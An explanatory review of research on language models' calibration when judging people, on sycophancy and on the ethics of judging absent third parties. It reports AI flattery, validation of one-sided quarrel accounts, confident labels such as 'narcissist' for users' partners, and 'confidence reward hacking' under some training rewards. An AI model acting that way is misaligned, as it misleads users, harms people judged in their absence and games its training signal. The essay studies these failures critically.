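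When the researchers asked for a yes or no, GPT-4.1 predicted success for 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more, so its stated probabilities were more inflated than its yes-or-no answers. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models overestimate beginners because the models are trained on experts' polished solutions. The sample of ten chemistry students is narrow, but a smaller model, WizardLM-2, also overestimated them.

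*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, November 2026) covered many more people. It used reactions from RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg. Two small Ministral models predicted how a user would react to another comment, given that user's earlier likes and dislikes. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 57,185 reactions by other users. The table compares the larger model with a simple rule that uses only the share of likes in the user's own history.

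| | Correct | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59% | 66% | 63% | 0.248 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 54% | 75% | 72% | 0.294 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 76% | 78% | 66% | 0.162 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and it did worse than the simple rule. Since 61% of all reactions were likes, predicting "like" every time would probably have beaten both the model and the rule. Fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.006 and made the model far more accurate.

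This is the strongest evidence here that a model's confidence about individuals can be made reliable, but the case is unusually convenient because a like takes a second to give and the site had tens of thousands on record. Schwager and colleagues also tested only one family of models for calibration. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 69% right without fine-tuning, but they couldn't check its calibration because Google doesn't reveal its probabilities.

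### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

These studies measure confidence in different ways. GPT-4.1's probabilities were part of its written answers, which makes them verbalised confidence. The Luxembourg study used token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so if a coach asks for a yes or no, a researcher with access to those probabilities can read off the probability of "yes". Yona and colleagues used agreement across repeated answers.

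The three measures can differ for the same question. When asked whether the midfielder will turn professional, a model might give its confidence that he won't as 80%, assign the token "no" a probability of 97%, and answer "no" ten times out of ten.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is especially misleading for forecasts. If the boy has a 10% chance of a contract, a model that always gives the likelier answer will say "no" every time, yet one in ten such boys will sign. The unanimous answers show that the model's output is stable, but the boy's future is as uncertain as before. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance that one particular answer is right from how often the model would be right over many attempts, and neither is the boy's chance of a contract.

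Studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best calibrated. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues had seven models judge whether students' science answers met marking criteria. The models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for agreement and 24 for token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with internal probabilities best and stated confidence worst. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

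One reason is that a model often reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues point out that if the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the token "C" will get a very high probability however weak the reasoning was. The confidence a model states as a number can also depend on how it is asked. In a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that asking in different but equivalent words changed the number by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points for the same answer.

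None of the confidence measures helped much in finding grading mistakes on the student answers. On average, a right grade had higher confidence than a wrong one only 54% to 66% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

### Why repeating the question doesn't help much

A model that repeatedly gives the same answer can still be wrong, though people naturally trust a repeated answer more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which 53 graduate students had models answer hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

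Asking a model the same question repeatedly averages out random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that affects every answer. A model that treats cheerful emails as a sign of honesty will still do so on the tenth attempt. Another company's model may make the same mistake. In a smaller check, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

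Models can also be consistent without being accurate when they judge people. GPT-4.1's predictions about the chemistry students correlated at about 0.77 from one run to the next, although they were barely better than chance. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews, personality ratings were highly repeatable but only weakly related to people's self-ratings.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this kind of stable error in 12 models that scored student essays. On 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest model's average was 219 points lower than the most lenient model's. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated about equally with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. Averaging repeated scores made each model more consistent but did not remove its bias. A student who submits her essay three times and gets about 520 each time may mostly have learned how strict the model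 is.

Confidence is also a weak guide to the accuracy of factual claims about people. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from model-written biographies and found that confidence was only modestly higher for supported claims than for contradicted ones.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential tests and found that one gave minimal credit for expressing uncertainty and the other nine gave none. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same incentive to guess in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to produce answers that earn a reward, if the reward depends only on correctness.

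Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer an assured tone, this training may make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a plausible invention can earn more reward than admitting ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such training may also distort token probabilities. If it does, the confidence a model states as a number can be a better guide to its accuracy than those probabilities.

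These explanations are plausible but less well established than the overconfidence. Ding, for example, considers preference training a possible cause of GPT-4.1's misplaced consistency but doesn't claim to have shown it.

A model's stated confidence is partly a matter of style. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models expressed more confidence when told to answer as an expert and less when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed. A coach who begins a prompt with "You are an experienced scout" may therefore get a more confident verdict that is no more likely to be right.

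### Recalibrating on known outcomes

The simplest remedy is to adjust a model's stated probabilities to match its record. Sunkavalli tested a form of this remedy on models that score essays, using human-scored essays to estimate each model's average bias and then subtracting it. With 100 such essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, and with ten it fell to 167. Most of the error remained because the models' scores also differed from the human scores in ways that varied from essay to essay.

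Before recalibration, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. After recalibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. Recalibration also has to be repeated when a model changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5.

For hiring, Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each job. A pilot can show where to set the cutoff for a shortlist, but the scores still wouldn't be probabilities. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) improved models' predictions of how individuals would answer survey questions by correcting the predicted answers. It does not adjust the models' stated confidence.

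A football association with records like those of Höner and colleagues could recalibrate a model's forecasts about academy places. The café owner can't do the same, because she would need a few hundred past verdicts on people's honesty and a reliable record of who was honest.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy changes the training reward so that confidence counts. Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

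$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its average reward is $0.6 \times 0.99 - 0.4 \times 0.81$, or 0.27. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.36, which is the most it can get.

A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average by stating $p$, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Other penalties can encourage deliberately wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and at $p = 0.5$ it would make the average reward for an honest attempt about −0.19. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that "confidence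 reward hacking" occurs in practical datasets.

Training for calibration can also carry over, at least partly, to unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on these questions from 31 to 18 percentage points when the researchers combined stated confidence with agreement.

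Nobody seems to have published a test of these rewards on judgments of ability or character. The Luxembourg study comes closest, because its model was fine-tuned to predict text that included each user's actual reaction, and ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. To train a model on predictions about people's careers, developers would have to wait years for outcomes or use old cases, in which the model may recognise the person.

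### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid mistakes by answering only when it is confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The paper doesn't cover judgments of people.

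Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that, when grading people's work, even the best-performing models could have kept errors below 5% only by deciding about 11% to 20% of cases and abstaining on the rest. For job applications, *CreateScore* (2026) used 200 invented CVs to test a system in which a small model decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. It concludes that the system's measure of uncertainty needs improvement before it can be said to identify the ambiguous cases.

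Abstention also works badly when success is rare. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a verdict only when it is at least 90% sure. In the German data, an average under-12 player had about a 9% chance of reaching an academy, so the model would answer "no" for him. A boy whose tactical rating was one standard deviation higher had about a 14% chance. The model would decline to answer for him, because "no" would be right only about 86% of the time. The coach would learn more from the two percentages.

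## What happens when the person judged is the user, or someone only the user describes?

In most studies so far, researchers chose what the model read, but in ordinary conversations the user chooses, and usually hopes for a particular answer. People ask chatbots whether their novel is any good or whether a partner is treating them badly, and they decide which chapter to paste in and which quarrel to describe. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the evidence supports.

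### Praise for the user's own work

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began uncritically praising virtually any idea a user had. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable", and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the explanation quoted in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), this reward weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

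Models released since then still overpraise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often, allowing for the fact that praise that suits a five-year-old who solves a sum would be absurd for a mathematics professor. They gave four models short contributions from invented users, along with clues to how able each user was. For each reply they calculated

$$\text{excess praise} = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

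Here $P$ is the amount of praise in the reply and $W$ is the amount the user deserved. $W$ rises with the gap between the quality of the contribution, $V$, and what one would expect from that user, $E$, but the S-shaped function $\sigma$ limits how high it can go. The researchers chose the constants to fit their own judgments of which replies overpraised.

| Model | Replies with excess praise | The same, when the user adds "What do you think?" |
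|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

(GPT-5.4's true increase may be larger, because its reported overall rate of 15.1% should lie midway between its two figures and doesn't.)

Rates of overpraise vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, where the questions have right answers, but in 41.9% of replies to users' moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. Like moral reasoning, a novel can't be checked against a right answer. When a user offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

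Praise from these models also has poor resolution. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the replies into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. For GPT-5.4, deserved praise was nearly 200 times greater in the top group than in the bottom one, but actual praise was only about four times greater. The 200 depends on the researchers' own scale, so it shouldn't be taken too literally, but writers can still learn very little from a compliment that both good and bad work receive.

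What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the method judged some of the same replies. Their agreement was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Flattery can become much more extreme in a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One described an idea as the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how common such flattery is overall.

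### What a pasted chapter can show

A user who pastes in a chapter gives the model evidence about that chapter. The model can point out that the dialogue is stiff or that the plot stalls, and the user can check. The model needs more evidence to judge the writer's talent, because the writer picked the chapter and it may not be typical of their work.

Suppose a user has written ten stories and shows the model the best one. That story would be expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations better than her average, so a model that graded it perfectly would still overrate her if it took the story as typical. A discouraged student may instead paste in the essay that got his worst mark, which would lead the model to underrate him. The model can't correct for this kind of selection unless it knows how the user chose.

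A chatbot may also assess a text differently when told who wrote it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which many chatbots reliably gave more positive feedback on things the user was invested in. A writer who wants a less flattering opinion could try not mentioning that the story is hers.

Some newer models refuse to judge a writer from a text. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a person who wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from that writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer. Claude Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. This is one example, which the model's developer selected.

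### One side of a quarrel

Suppose the café owner went into business with the partner she was unsure about, and a year later she asks a chatbot whether her partner is a bully. The chatbot has to judge the partner using only her opponent's account.

Researchers have mostly studied these cases with posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases. On general requests for advice, they affirmed the user's actions 48% more often than people did.

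Disagreeing with Reddit isn't necessarily sycophancy, though. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) notes that models may simply make different moral judgments from people. A model that judges it fine to skip a cousin's wedding will side with whoever skipped it, even if the cousin is the one asking.

### Swapping the narrator

A better test is to let the other person tell the story. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts whose authors had won the vote, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other side's point of view. They then asked models for a one-word verdict on each version. The score is the share of quarrels in which a model cleared both narrators:

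$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(p_i)\, s(p_i')$$

where $s$ is 1 if the model tells the narrator they aren't at fault and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the original post, and $p_i'$ is the rewritten one.

The score also limits how much a user can learn from hearing "you're not in the wrong". If the two sides of these quarrels asked equally often, at most $1/(1+S)$ of these verdicts could match the readers' vote.

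| Model | Cleared both narrators | Most that "not in the wrong" could be right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 71% |
| Average of 11 models | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 60% |

A chatbot can clear both narrators without contradicting itself, because the two versions are different accounts. GPT-4o may also have made the second narrator more sympathetic than the real one would have been. If each side leaves out what counts against it, "not in the wrong" could be a fair reading of both. But the verdict the café owner gets would then apply only to her account, and the same chatbot could give her partner the opposite verdict.

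These models are old, and there are signs of improvement. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found less of this behaviour when testing DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. One-word verdicts may also make models look more even-handed than they are in conversation. GPT-5's one-word verdicts cleared both narrators in only 22% of the quarrels, but in 81% its longer replies accepted both sides' framing of events.

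Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effect of asking for a verdict. Four models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when told to choose a verdict, but only 9.2% of the time when given the story without instructions. Some of the drop came from replies that gave no verdict, but many of the others offered validation and practical advice. People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word ruling, so the 9.2% figure is probably closer to what they get.

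The researchers also edited 2,939 of the forum's posts without changing the conflict each one described. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%.

When narrators defended themselves by adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models were slightly more likely to blame them. Adding that the other person had done this kind of thing before shifted the most blame onto that person, though no model could check whether it was true.

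Results from 2026 suggest the problem is smaller in some models but hasn't gone away. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), models tended to validate users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Even in work conflicts, some models took the user's side when the user described the other person as unreasonable, which is probably how the café owner would describe her partner.

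Anthropic looked for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic grader found it in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

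Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that resembled these cases. In a test graded by another Claude model, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. Anthropic concedes that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, since much else had changed between the models.

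### "Is she a narcissist?"

An account can be entirely true and still mislead. Suppose the café owner's partner loses her temper one day in fifty, or about 22 days over three years. If the owner accurately describes ten of those days, the model will read about a woman who seems to be always shouting. Averaging over many acts doesn't help when somebody has picked the worst ones. The owner might also leave out context that the partner would add, such as that the owner had forgotten to pay the staff on four of those days.

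A clinical label is an even stronger claim. A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires a lasting pattern across many areas of life and an assessment by a clinician. Suppose that 5% of business partners would meet the definition, that 80% of those would provoke a complaint like the owner's, and that 20% of other partners would too, perhaps during a bad year. A complaint would then raise the probability that a partner has the disorder from 5% to about 17%, so the label would still be wrong about five times out of six.

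*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which the AI confidently called users' partners and relatives "narcissistic", "toxic" or "gaslighting". Some users sent messages the AI had drafted without changing a word, or planned separations based on its judgments. According to The Decoder, the study covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and the people affected initially rated their conversations positively. The researchers were looking for harmful patterns, and Anthropic considers the vast majority of such conversations helpful.

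A model can respond to a user's label for someone without adopting it. When a user in the *ELEPHANT* tests mentioned having "a psycho girlfriend", GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead and asked what had been happening.

A model can usually believe what users admit about themselves, even in a one-sided account, because people have little reason to invent facts that make them look bad. In another *ELEPHANT* example, a user confessed to pretending to be broke in front of a girlfriend of two years. The confession was good evidence of deception, but GPT-4o replied that the user wasn't at fault and attributed the lie to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

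In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a model hedges or gives vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. Models did this in 84% of replies to general requests for advice, compared with 21% for people. Vagueness about what the user admits having done may well be a way of avoiding offence. But hedging about the absent partner's character is appropriate given the evidence, so a lower score on this measure isn't always better.

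Caution can also do harm. Someone who describes being hit by a partner may already doubt her own judgment, and a reply about hearing both sides could make that worse. An AI system can tell her that hitting is violence and help her get somewhere safe without judging her partner's character.

### What people do with the answer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also tested how a sycophantic reply affects the person who receives it, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to do one or the other.

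| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | How right people felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel | +25% | −10% |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

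The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments measured intentions and letters, but nobody checked who apologised in real life. Some participants in the real quarrels may also have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. Still, the third experiment shows that a chatbot that has heard one side can move people's view of a real dispute in either direction.

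People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% better and trusted the model more. A developer who trains on users' ratings will therefore tend to get a model that endorses more, much as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up button.

### Encouragement and false hope

A teacher might object that some overpraise is good for people. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise psychological research which found that praise can increase motivation and persistence. Early discouragement can also be wrong. One of the girls whom Germany's national handball coaches passed over later reached the national team. If a chatbot had told her at 13 to give up and she had listened, the forecast that she would not succeed would have looked correct.

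However, the same research suggests that praise helps only when people believe they have earned it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users and found that some lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Others didn't mind the flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that praise from an AI can raise people's belief in themselves in the short term but make them more likely to disregard criticism later. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

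Encouragement can also change a person's odds of success. Suppose a novelist has a 2% chance of ever making a living from her books, and encouragement would raise it to 4% by making her work harder. That is a good reason to encourage her. But if the model tells every such novelist that she will succeed, it will be wrong 96% of the time. Whether 4% is enough depends on what she would give up. It may be plenty if she enjoys writing in the evenings, but far too little if she is about to resign from her job.

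It also matters what the praise is about. Psychologists have linked praise for the person, such as "you're brilliant", to self-worth that depends on success, and praise for how someone worked to greater persistence. The second kind is often easier to justify as well. "You cut the slow opening, and the chapter is better for it" reports something the novelist did, and she can compare the drafts. (A model that has seen only the final draft has no basis for telling her that she worked hard.)

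A model can do all of this warmly. In their first experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whether the reply endorsed or criticised them. So a model could thank the novelist for sharing her chapter, tell her which scene works best, and still put her chances at 4%.

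## What do honesty, fairness and law require of a statement about a real person?

Unlike a novelist who asks about her chance of making a living from her books and is told it is 4%, the café owner's business partner didn't ask to be judged. She isn't in the conversation to correct the owner's account, and she could lose her livelihood over a chatbot's judgment of her honesty. Even a judgment that fits the evidence may be unfair to her or illegal.

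### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on how the model should behave. The January 2026 version asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence. It rules out white lies and flattery, and discourages deliberate vagueness. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as this misleads nobody. The constitution calls this being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". When Anthropic announced the document, it said the constitution gives advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information.

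OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the more detailed wording of earlier versions is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

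In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives two examples of mistakes a model might make while carrying out a task it has understood: a wrong dose of medicine, and inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person. It lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies. OpenAI also tells the model to give honest criticism of a user's work instead of acting like "a sponge that doles out praise". It tells the model not to supply private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online, but allows more latitude for public figures.

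OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. The café owner could therefore ask for the most one-sided case against her partner that the facts allow, but she shouldn't get one just because she sounds angry. The question "Why is my partner such a narcissist?" contains a false or unsupported premise, and an August 2026 update described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* clarified how models should handle such premises.

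Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### What the norms leave open

The 2025 Model Spec ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for a factual question, such as the capital of Australia, but works badly for a forecast about the 17-year-old midfielder. If the model puts his chance of a contract at 10% and he signs one, the reply looks like a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below no answer. Yet the forecast may have been sound, and it was more useful to the coach than a refusal.

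A general instruction to be calibrated also doesn't specify which set of statements it applies to. A model could be calibrated across all the questions people ask it and still be badly overconfident about strangers' honesty, because questions about that are a tiny share of the total. The passages above don't set a separate standard for these questions, or specify how much evidence a model needs before it moves from "she shouted at the staff on Tuesday" to "she is a bully".

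The privacy rule mostly concerns disclosure. If the owner supplies all the facts herself, the model reveals nothing by calling her partner dishonest. The partner's complaint would be that the model drew a damaging conclusion from one side's evidence. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider the interests of people outside the conversation, including the partner, but leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. Philosophers have argued for most of the past decade about whether such harm should raise the amount of evidence needed.

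### Can a belief wrong someone?

Evidentialism is the view that what a person should believe depends only on the evidence. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that the partner is stealing, then 70% is the right degree of confidence, however much the thought would hurt her.

The standard test case has become an incident from 1995. The Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose nine in ten of the Black men in the building that evening worked there. Someone who assumed that any one of them was staff would usually be right. Most people still think she wronged Franklin, and some philosophers think she did so even before she spoke.

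Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, apart from anything the believer goes on to do. This is called doxastic wronging, from the Greek for belief. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. He proudly refuses every drink at a reception, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. She has good evidence and hasn't accused him of anything, but he still feels that she owes him an apology. Basu and Schroeder think he is right.

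Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified, typically by raising the amount of evidence required when a mistake would harm or demean someone. For example, a wife's evidence might be enough to conclude that a stranger had been drinking, but not enough to conclude that her husband had, when he has worked hard to stop.

Sarah Moss's *Moral Encroachment* (2018) applies the idea to statistics about groups. She proposes that when we form an opinion of someone, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. On her view, someone who knows that Franklin might be an exception and takes that seriously doesn't know that he is a member of staff. Moss extends this to opinions about probabilities, so even "he is probably a member of staff" can fall short of knowledge, although the statistics support it.

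Renée Bolinger makes a more modest claim in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020). She separates how confident someone is of something from whether they accept it, meaning that they take it for granted when they reason and act. Someone can be 90% confident that Franklin works at the club without treating it as settled. A person who accepts it stops watching for signs that he doesn't, and their mistakes harm Franklin and the few others like him, who meet the same mistake again and again.

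### The case against

One objection is that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what went wrong. Franklin pointed out afterwards that all the club's attendants wore uniforms and he wasn't wearing one, so the woman had overlooked the best evidence available. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that beliefs which seem morally wrong usually have some such flaw, so justification doesn't need an additional moral standard. The sober husband is a harder case for her, because his wife hasn't obviously overlooked anything. But the wife may have concluded that he had been drinking when the smell was only a reason to worry.

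Encroachment also has the odd result that two people with identical evidence could differ in what they are entitled to believe. Suppose two managers read the same file on a missing €400, and only one knows that the suspect would lose her visa if dismissed. The risk to her visa gives that manager a strong reason to check the file again before acting, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to think she is innocent. David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject the whole idea in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*.

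The most important objection in the café case is that mistakes hurt people on both sides. If the partner really is emptying the till, the waiters may not get their wages. Requiring more evidence before anyone thinks badly of the partner moves some of the risk from her to the waiters, who, like her, aren't in the conversation. Defenders of encroachment can answer that the stakes on both sides count, but then their theory no longer favours the person being judged.

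I doubt the sober husband's case can be decided without settling what husbands and wives owe each other, and a chatbot and a stranger don't have those obligations to each other.

People who disagree about whether a spouse's private thoughts can wrong their partner all agree that accusations and dismissals can wrong people. A chatbot's reply is closer to an accusation than to a private thought.

### The same probability, a higher bar

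A middle position follows from Bolinger's distinction. The evidence alone fixes the probability, and the harm from a mistake determines how high the probability must be before someone asserts the claim or acts on it. If a wrongful act does harm $C_{\text{wrong}}$ and a wrongful failure to act does harm $C_{\text{missed}}$, acting does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

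Suppose the owner puts the chance that her partner is stealing at 30%. If a false accusation would be nine times as bad as letting a thief go unaccused for another month, she needs to be 90% sure before she accuses anyone. Counting the till every evening does very little harm if the partner is honest. If missing a theft would be nine times as bad as a needless count, she should count once the chance of theft reaches 10%. She should therefore count the till and say nothing, using the same 30% estimate for both decisions.

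This gives defenders of moral encroachment most of what they want without requiring anyone to misjudge the odds. It also suits an AI system, which can give the owner a probability for a specific purpose while declining to call her partner a thief.

A puzzle from legal philosophy suggests that a higher probability isn't always enough to justify a judgment against someone. Jonathan Cohen imagined in 1977 that 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any given spectator is then more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, which nominally meets the standard of proof in a civil case, yet few people think a court should make a random spectator pay. They are still reluctant if only ten paid and the probability is 99%. Moss would reply that the statistic leaves open the possibility that this spectator is an exception, but courts rely on witnesses, and the testimony of a witness who is right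 99% of the time leaves open that possibility too.

Enoch, Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a better explanation in 2012. The attendance figures would have been the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid, while a witness at the gate would probably have reported something different. Applied to the café, a study showing that 5% of business partners steal doesn't depend on anything this partner did. A till that comes up short only on her shifts does. (The objection that a forecast treats someone as a statistic is a different one, since every forecast relies on comparisons with other people.)

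### Equal calibration and equal mistakes

Changing the threshold does not solve one problem of fairness between groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and both claims were broadly correct.

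Suppose a model forecasts which boys will get an academy place, and every forecast is either 80% or 20%. Clubs favour boys born early in the year, so they get places more often. A coach recommends every boy whose forecast is 80%.

| | Born early in the year | Born late in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Boys forecast at 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Boys forecast at 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Boys who get a place | 50 | 32 |
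| Share of those boys the coach overlooked | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the other boys he recommended | 20% | 6% |

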